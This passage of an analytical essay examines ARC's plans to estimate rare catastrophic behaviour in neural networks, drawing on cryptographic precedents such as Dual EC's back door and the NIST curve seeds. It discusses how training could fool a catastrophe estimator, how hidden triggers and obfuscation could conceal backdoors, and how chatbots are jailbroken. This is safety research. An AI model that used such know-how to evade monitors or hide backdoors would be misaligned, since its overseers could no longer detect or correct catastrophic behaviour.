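*Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) instead trains one small digit classifier 1,000 times from new random weights and studies how Gaussian the weights remain. Comparing many trained networks can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single one, but an estimator has to work with the weights of one network. Results from many networks can differ greatly from results from one, as they do for the two-weight network.

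### Advice as long as the network

The rainbow experiments show that describing structure with a covariance matrix for each layer can miss a lot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not want to choose the form of the description in advance. Under the matching sampling principle it set out in 2025, every kind of network has an estimator, and every particular set of weights has advice that makes the estimator work. The advice cannot be much longer than the list of weights. With it, the estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time.

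As a first attempt, this had an obvious loophole, because the advice could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The advice π has to be ready before anyone picks c at random, and the estimator must then estimate the network's average output over x. If G(c, π) is the estimate and M(c, x) is the network's output, the requirement is

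E_c[(G(c, π) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling with that many runs. There are usually far too many contexts for the advice to list an answer for each one.

The advice should describe structure and leave out accidents. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple estimate predicts 50%. The cause might be gates that share inputs, which the advice should then identify. Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 possible settings. The advice then needs to identify only those ten bits. The estimator can try all 1,024 settings, or try as many as time allows and assume the rest split evenly.

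ARC hopes to collect the advice for a trained network during training, partly because the network's structure might be hidden in the finished weights, as in a deliberately obfuscated program. Some of this advice would be impossible to verify. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. An algorithm run alongside the procedure could record this, but the surviving weights contain no short proof of it, so the estimator has to use the record without verifying it. ARC accepts this limitation. Avoiding it would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

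Nobody knows yet what form the advice should take. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center suggests a compressed account of the weights. One measure of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million random bits have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string will output them, but they have no structure worth describing. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For random bits that program is very short, because the set can be all strings of that length.

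On this view, a strange set of weights is an ordinary draw from some other distribution, and the advice describes that distribution. The covariances in the rainbow model are a simple example of such advice. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. A very short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all its weights, but running it means repeating the training. The researcher therefore suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

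### Does every failure have an explanation?

All of this assumes that whenever the default fails, there is a reason to find. ARC calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle. For example, suppose a seemingly random reversible circuit on N bits returns every input unchanged. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, the chance of this would be 1/(2ᴺ)!, or about one in 21 trillion even for N = 4. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first. According to the principle, a reason always exists, and in a suitable language it is not much longer than the statement it explains.

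David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, says that the team tested this principle on many famous theorems and conjectures and found a simple argument for most of them. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it. Matolcsi pointed out in 2025 that the principle committed ARC to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had overlooked a simple explanation.

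The principle is hard to refute with a single example because ARC can always reply that the explanation hasn't been found yet. Explanations are sometimes found late, as with the identity behind a³ + b³ = c³. But someone who relies on an estimate today needs an explanation that has already been found.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, raised a more basic objection. Statistical arguments and proofs both work well in mathematics, but he saw no reason to expect a single theory to combine them. Chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA, he argued, but that does not imply that their subjects have a common theory. He later changed his mind, partly after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If surprising behaviour in a circuit usually has a cause in its code, a full account of those causes must include both kinds of argument.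 For example, a circuit might output mostly 1s for the statistical reason that it ends with many OR gates, or always output 0 for the logical reason that its last instruction sets the output to 0.

Vaintrob still thinks any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will fail. For example, a program could search for counterexamples to a conjecture and output 0 until it finds one. If it always outputs 0, a complete explanation has to include why the conjecture is true, but logicians have shown that some true statements have no proof within a given system. Cryptography creates another obstacle, because a program can have a surprising property for a reason nobody can find or check without a secret key.

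He does not consider these obstacles fatal, since mathematicians make progress despite unprovable statements, and the worst cases may never arise in a realistic network. More practically, he argues that no general rule determines which parts of a computation to treat as independent, so researchers have to justify each choice for the particular kind of circuit or network they are studying. I find this persuasive, and it weakens the reply. Assuming conditional independence needs justification just as assuming plain independence does, and knowing one cause of a correlation is not a reason to think there are no others.

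The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still has no non-trivial example that it fully understands. A researcher there says that finding good examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continuing to fail to find them would be "a huge red flag".

### Which facts need an explanation

Matolcsi worries mainly about facts that a network learns from data. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world, and nothing in its weights could explain those events. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some facts like this as given. But if it can take any regularity as given, it could include "the model behaves well whenever we test it", which is what ARC needs to explain. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

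He also doubted that a search for explanations would look in the right places. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects these facts. A search that rewards deeper explanations might look for the theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and run out of compute before reaching anything that matters for safety. He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%.

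ARC answered these objections in 2026. It no longer wants to accept any unexplained facts about a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess network's chance of winning from the network's weights and the rules of chess. Only facts about an unknown source of data, such as internet text, may go unexplained.

ARC also gave up the idea of choosing which behaviours to explain. It now wants one explanation of the whole network that helps answer any typical question about it. For a network with a trillion weights, this explanation might contain a trillion numbers. A very specific question might require a little extra advice. The estimator would handle unstructured details by running for longer, as it does for a random network.

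ARC prefers to draw the line at the simplest facts that are enough to derive the network's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. An explanation built from simple facts should therefore have to derive the good behaviour from something else.

This position is clearer and easier to test than the one Matolcsi criticised. ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number in a list involve no facts about the outside world, so they should be fully explainable, but so far ARC has fully explained only the smallest. Its answer about simple facts is more speculative. ARC expects to be able to test that answer soon after it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it cannot yet do.

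### Whether this is still the same precedent

Cryptographers also make exceptions for known structure. They know that SHA-256 allows length extension, and they use HMAC where this would be a problem. The calculation for trails in AES uses a form of conditional independence, because each difference depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Beyne and Rijmen's corrections for individual keys account for further structure.

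But the known exceptions for a standard hash function fit on a few pages, and most users can ignore all but one or two of them. For a network, ARC allows the advice to be as long as the list of weights. If an estimate actually needs that much advice, most of its accuracy comes from the advice rather than from the assumption that the rest is random. The random oracle model is attractive because it lets people reason about a hash function without studying its internal workings, and an estimator that needs a trillion numbers about a network's internal workings doesn't let them do that for the network.

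Evidence that no important structure has been missed would also have to come from a different source for trained networks than for SHA-256. Many people have searched SHA-256 for further structure without finding it, and everyone who uses the function can rely on that evidence. Each trained network has its own weights, so a failed search on one network is only indirect evidence about the next. Confidence in the method that finds the structure could carry over between networks. Researchers could test the method by training many networks, collecting advice on each, and comparing the resulting estimates with measurements that the method had not seen.

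On this reply, assuming independence is a reasonable last step in analyzing a network, after most of the analysis is done, but hash functions are no longer the precedent for it. The assumption would instead need a record of accurate predictions, as it has in number theory, and ARC has such a record only for random networks. Researchers could also build that record only on questions they can check by sampling, but ARC most wants to use its estimates where sampling fails.

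## Averages, rare events and adversaries

The fourth premise is that the correlations training creates affect the quantities researchers want to estimate. Wu and Hilton's experiment with rare tokens supports this for one kind of question, but the size of the effect varies a lot between questions. Suppose pairs of quantities have a correlation of 0.01, which takes roughly 10,000 samples to detect. An estimate that ignores this correlation can be off by 1%, by a factor of 11 or by a factor of ten billion, depending on what we are estimating.

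### Sums of weakly correlated quantities

Let X₁, …, Xₙ each have variance 1. The variance of their sum is

Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = n + Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where the last sum runs over all i ≠ j. The independence default sets that sum to zero. For 1,000 quantities it contains 999,000 covariances, so even tiny ones could matter.

| Correlation between pairs | Variance of the sum | Chance that the sum exceeds 150 |
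|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.01 or −0.01, with random signs | Typically within 14 of 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.01 for every pair | 10,990 | About 1 in 13 |

The sum has the same mean in every row, and the last column assumes that this mean is 0 and that the sum is roughly Gaussian. When the covariances have mixed signs, they mostly cancel, and the default variance estimate is off by about 1%. If they are all positive, they add up to 9,990, and the true variance is 11 times the estimate.

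Small positive correlations can limit how much averaging reduces variation. Suppose each quantity has a standard deviation of 1. If the quantities are independent, the average of a million of them has a standard deviation of 0.001. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.1, however many quantities we average. Even weaker negative correlations can also matter. If every pair of 1,000 quantities has a correlation of −1/999, their sum never varies.

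Training can set the next layer's weights so that covariances of mixed sign all add to the variance. If a feature of the input slightly raises some of 1,000 units and slightly lowers the others, a later unit that detects the feature gives positive weights to the first group and negative weights to the second. Every weighted covariance is then positive, and the default again underestimates the variance by a factor of 11.

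An analyst can easily catch errors of this kind by checking the variance of the weighted sum. A few dozen measurements of the sum would show that its variance is far too high, although testing any one pair of units would take thousands.

### Several conditions at once

Errors grow much faster when an event requires several conditions to hold at once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on random bits. Treating the two brackets as independent gives a 1/16 probability of outputting 1, but the true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

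The error grows exponentially with the number of brackets that share one bit. For k brackets, the default gives 1/4ᵏ, while the true probability is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. For ten brackets, the default gives about one in a million and the true probability is one in 2,048. For twenty, the figures are about one in a trillion and one in two million.

ARC's catastrophe detector raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each of which has probability 10⁻⁶. If the conditions were independent, the probability of an alarm would be 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose instead that one unusual kind of input, with probability 10⁻⁸, triggers all three. This input accounts for only 1% of the cases in which each condition holds, so the correlation between any two conditions is only 0.01. But the probability of an alarm is about 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate that assumes independence.

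Three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, but they have only a 3% chance of including one of the unusual inputs. If a researcher could generate typical inputs that satisfy the first condition, about 300 of them would have a 95% chance of including an unusual input.

Ruling out one common cause would not justify the figure of 10⁻¹⁸, which is right only if all common causes together have a probability well below 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose an analyst is 99.9% sure that the conditions are independent, and thinks that if they are not, a common cause produces them all with probability 10⁻⁸. Her overall probability of an alarm should be about 0.001 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹¹, ten million times the estimate. This result depends mainly on how much she trusts the argument for independence.

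The same risk applies when we multiply 256 probabilities to estimate how often SHA-256 returns all zeros. If a small class of inputs tended to give zeros, the estimate could be far too low. But cryptanalysts have searched SHA-256 for patterns more thoroughly than anyone has searched a typical trained network for shared causes of failure.

### When someone chooses the input

Averages and probabilities describe inputs that nobody has chosen to cause trouble. Cryptographers hold hash functions to a stricter standard. They assume that an attacker chooses the input and needs only one exploitable correlation. MD5 fails this standard, although its digests of ordinary files still look random.

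Small changes to an input can affect a network's output much more when their effects add up than when they are random. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of 0.01 and −0.01. Changing each pixel by ε in a random direction typically changes the total by about ε. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of the pixel's weight can change the total by 100ε. De Palma and colleagues found a similar gap between random and well-chosen bit flips even in random networks.

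An attacker may also have stored information about the hash function before the attack. Dodis, Jain and colleagues explain in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input* that the random oracle model predicts security well against attackers without such information but is often too optimistic about attackers who have it. In the extreme case, the attacker's program contains a collision. Every hash function has collisions, so such a program exists even if nobody knows how to write it.

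Attackers can crack passwords faster by using information computed in advance. Suppose a website stores unsalted digests of passwords drawn from 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about a trillion. If the hash function is a random oracle, an attacker without such information has to try about half of the possibilities to recover one password. Martin Hellman found a way to do most of this work once and store a summary. With a table of about 100 million entries, an attacker can then recover a typical password in about 100 million steps. Dodis and colleagues note that people use rainbow tables, which grew out of this idea, to crack weak passwords on a massive scale.

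The usual defence against precomputed tables is salting, which adds a random string, the salt, to each password before hashing it, so that a table made for one salt is useless for another. In 2007, Dominique Unruh proposed a version of the random oracle model in which the attacker starts with limited information about the oracle. Dodis and colleagues proved that salting defeats this kind of preparation in general, including for schemes that also depend on other hard problems.

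Under the matching sampling principle of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an estimate has to be accurate on average over random contexts, and ARC expects this only for questions that are "not adversarially selected". One reason is that a network might run part of its input as a program. The advice has to be ready before anyone chooses the program, so an estimator that was accurate for every input would have to predict any program's behaviour without advice about that program.

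The difference between the two standards can be large. Suppose a probability estimator has an average squared error of one in a million. It could be almost perfect on most contexts and still give 0 instead of 1 on one context in a million. A random user would rarely encounter such a context, but an attacker would look for one.

ARC's plan involves this kind of search. Its starting point is a simple alignment scheme in which one process looks for a distribution of inputs on which the model behaves catastrophically, while another adjusts the model to make catastrophes rarer. ARC wants the scheme to cover even inputs that nobody can find. For example, a model might misbehave only when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The chance that a random 1,024-bit number is one of these factors is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so an average-case estimate of nearly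 zero would be correct, but anyone who factored the number could trigger the misbehaviour at will.

### What training selects for

Selection can spoil an estimate even when nobody intends it to. Suppose an estimator's errors on random networks are Gaussian and average zero. If a developer draws a million random networks and keeps the one whose true output is furthest above its estimate, the error for that network will be nearly five standard deviations.

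More selection makes this worse, because the largest error among 2ᵐ candidates is roughly √(1.4m) standard deviations, or about 37 for m = 1,000. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so offsetting selection among 2ᵐ candidates takes about m times as many samples. ARC would therefore have to run its estimator for much longer if it could not trust a record of how training had selected the weights.

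Gradient descent mostly strengthens correlations that affect behaviours the loss measures. Developers can usually measure those behaviours directly too, so the resulting errors are easy to find. Correlations that affect other behaviours arise as side effects, and there is less reason to expect them to bias an estimate in any particular direction.

That would change if developers trained a model on the estimate itself, as ARC hopes to do. Gradient descent could then lower the estimate either by making catastrophes rarer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. Developers could sample outputs to find out which had happened if the behaviour were common, but not if its probability were 10⁻¹². ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when models are trained to lower its estimates. Good results on random networks cannot show that an estimator has this property.

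### Pieces that cannot conspire

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, said in 2026 that he wants to address this problem by breaking a network into pieces that "can't conspire against you". Each piece should be simple enough to be harmless by itself, and the pieces should be unable to coordinate.

Analysing one neuron at a time would meet the first half of this requirement but not the second. A single neuron cannot deceive anyone, but Winer points out that deception, like all thinking, depends on how the parts interact. A neuron's behaviour is simple given the previous layer's activations, but its behaviour on one input is related to its behaviour on other inputs and to the behaviour of other neurons. In many of its methods, ARC therefore writes an estimate as a combination of terms that nobody has reason to think are correlated.

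I doubt that this is enough to rule out a conspiracy, because a network's units could be coordinated even when an analyst has no reason to suspect a correlation. The example of two coin tosses and their XOR can be extended to 20 bits, where 19 are fair tosses and the last is set so that the total number of 1s is even. Tests on any smaller group of these bits would find no correlation. If a network fails only when the number of 1s is odd, the default assumption of independence predicts failure half the time, but the network never fails. If the last bit were instead set to make the total odd, the network would always fail. A layer of 1,000 units has about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, far too many to check.

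Winer does not extend this suspicion to the outside world, because nobody has optimised it to look good to developers. For example, we could not learn from the weights how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so he accepts learning that from samples. A mechanistic estimate can also use samples. If inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, we can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output from the weights.

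He allows for one exception, data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data. A public chatbot also receives messages from people trying to make it misbehave, who adapt when a method stops working. The contrast between optimised weights and an indifferent world is therefore useful for thinking about ordinary users but not attackers.

### A generator with a skeleton key

Based on the arguments so far, networks seem to be the harder case, but designers of cryptography can hide structure so well that nobody else can find it. Ordinary training may not have this problem.

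The best-known example is Dual EC, a pseudorandom number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It is not a hash function, but it had a similar job, which was to produce numbers that nobody could predict. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain its back door. The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that we can add together. Adding P to itself s times gives sP, which is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from P and sP. Writing x(·) for the first coordinate of a point, the generator keeps a secret number s and works like this:

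1. It outputs x(sQ), after dropping the top 16 bits.
2. It replaces s with x(sP) and repeats.

There is always a number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover the point sQ from a single output. Multiplying that point by d gives dsQ = sP, whose first coordinate is the generator's next secret number, which determines all later outputs.

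Someone who picks d first can easily produce a matching pair of points, but anyone who sees only the points would have to solve the hard problem to find d. Inspecting the algorithm therefore shows that a key exists but not whether anyone has it. Bernstein and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) generated the points "in a secure, classified way". A 2004 email shows that the agency had rejected a way of choosing Q that would have made d much harder to know.

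Public analysts did find flaws. In 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the outputs were biased, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack. Producing far fewer bits at each step would have removed the bias and, as it turned out, closed the back door too, but NIST published the standard without that change. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

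In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST (2013) then recommended against using Dual EC, and removed it from the standard in 2015. It had been the default generator in a widely used library from RSA Security. Bernstein's team and others tested the attack on that library by replacing P and Q with points for which they knew d. With one version, a cluster of 16 processors recovered the secret state in less than three seconds.

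The equivalent in a network would be a correlation that someone could exploit but that no feasible test of the weights could reveal. Nothing suggests that gradient descent would produce one by accident, since doing so would require solving a problem that cryptographers cannot solve.

The Dual EC case is also only a limited warning about hash functions. Dual EC was slow and built on algebra, and its critics noticed early that nobody had explained its constants, whereas Keccak's designers explained theirs.

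### Where the NIST curves came from

The elliptic curves themselves attracted similar suspicion, which has mostly faded. NIST published several in 2000, including P-256, the curve used in the basic version of Dual EC. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that the designers made each curve by running an arbitrary seed through the hash function SHA-1 and deriving some of the curve's parameters from the result. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them.

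Hashing was supposed to prevent anyone from choosing a weak curve directly, but they could still search for a seed that produced one. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, its staff could have found one by hashing about a million seeds. It is reasonable to treat SHA-1's output as random when someone picks a seed without looking at the result, but not when they try a million seeds and keep the one whose result they want.

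In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier reports a rumour that the seeds were hashes of English sentences. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had picked them, died in 2023, and Valsorda offered a prize that year for recovering the original sentences.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the model set aside the story about sentences and tested 34 variants of random number generators from the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which pointed to a standard generator called lrand48. The model reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on a computer's clock. The seed for P-256 was candidate number 1,842 in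 a run that began on 16 August 1997.

Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* adds that ten recovered states each reproduced all 160 bits of a seed. That could hardly be a coincidence. There are 2³² possible starting values, and even a million candidates from each would make only about 2⁵² strings, so an unrelated 160-bit seed would match one of them with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

ynet's *תעלומה בת 25 שנה נפתרה בחצי שעה* reports that Valsorda reproduced the result. It also notes that the discovery does not completely rule out a deliberate weakness, but makes one much less likely. Some room for selection remains. The recovered clock times run from May 1997 to April 1998, and someone could in principle have tried many starting times in that period. Nobody has explained why the program passed over some candidates that also met the requirements, such as number 876 for P-256. The seed of another curve, B-163,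 and the origin of several curves' base points are still unexplained too. Enter.co reports that Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible.

The seeds and Dual EC show how much it matters whether someone hid the structure. With the seeds, anyone could check the answer completely once the model guessed the right generator. People suspected Dual EC for years and correctly described its back door, but this did not establish who knew d.

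### Programs that resist inspection

People can deliberately hide structure in neural networks, as they can in cryptography. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is part of a line of research showing this.

A more general obstacle to inspecting finished weights is indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of equal length give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The Alignment Research Center notes that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible.

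Suppose one version of ARC's catastrophe detector computes its three conditions in separate, readable blocks, so that an analyst can see why they are independent. Another version gives the same outputs through tangled code. After obfuscation, the two would look alike, and the analyst could no longer see the reason for the 10⁻¹⁸ estimate in either. The analyst could still run the program, but alarms would be far too rare to observe.

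*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes inspectors who can only query a model from those who can also read its weights and training data. If a backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden from the first group, obfuscation can extend that guarantee to the second. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that such obfuscation is still impractical. The obfuscation result therefore shows that no method of reading finished weights can work on every possible network, but it doesn't show that these methods will fail on networks people actually train. ARC wants to watch training partly to avoid this worst case.

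### Whether learned structure is easier to find

Gradient descent is a local search, so it mostly finds structure that it can build in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. This is a reason for optimism, because the dependence that is hardest for an analyst to detect is also hard for training to discover. If 20 bits must have an even total, a network can predict the last bit perfectly from the other 19, but no better than chance from only 18 of them. The gradient therefore gives almost no indication of which way to go until the network uses nearly all the bits.

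Structure that training builds gradually should leave simpler traces, such as correlations between pairs of units or unusually large singular values. Analysts can also compare the network with its earlier versions. Analysts of Dual EC had no such evidence, because its designers could choose d before anyone else saw the points.

Noticing structure is much easier than describing it well enough to correct an estimate, as ARC found with its network of 432 weights. A network can also learn a rule that depends on three bits far more easily than one that depends on 20, and a three-bit rule is enough to cause errors in an estimator that tracks only pairs.

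The argument from local search also applies only to the weights. A capable model may have learned some cryptography and could use it at run time, for example to check whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048. It could then respond to the factors even if gradient descent never found them.

### Which quantities the correlations affect

The fourth premise is too broad. Many averages, especially those that training did not target, hardly depend on weak correlations. Where training did target an output, the correlations can make the default badly wrong, but a modest number of samples will usually reveal the error.

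The premise is much stronger for rare events. One weak common cause created by training would be enough to make an estimate like 10⁻¹⁸ wrong by many orders of magnitude, and sampling would probably not reveal it. Wu and Hilton's results suggest that such dependence occurs in practice, though their experiment could not show how much of it came from training.

The average size of the correlations hardly matters against an adversary, who needs only one that she can find and use. So far, no publicly known correlation breaks SHA-256's main security goals. People regularly exploit correlations in trained networks, for example by persuading chatbots to break their rules, and an estimate that is accurate for ordinary inputs does not make the networks any safer from these attacks.
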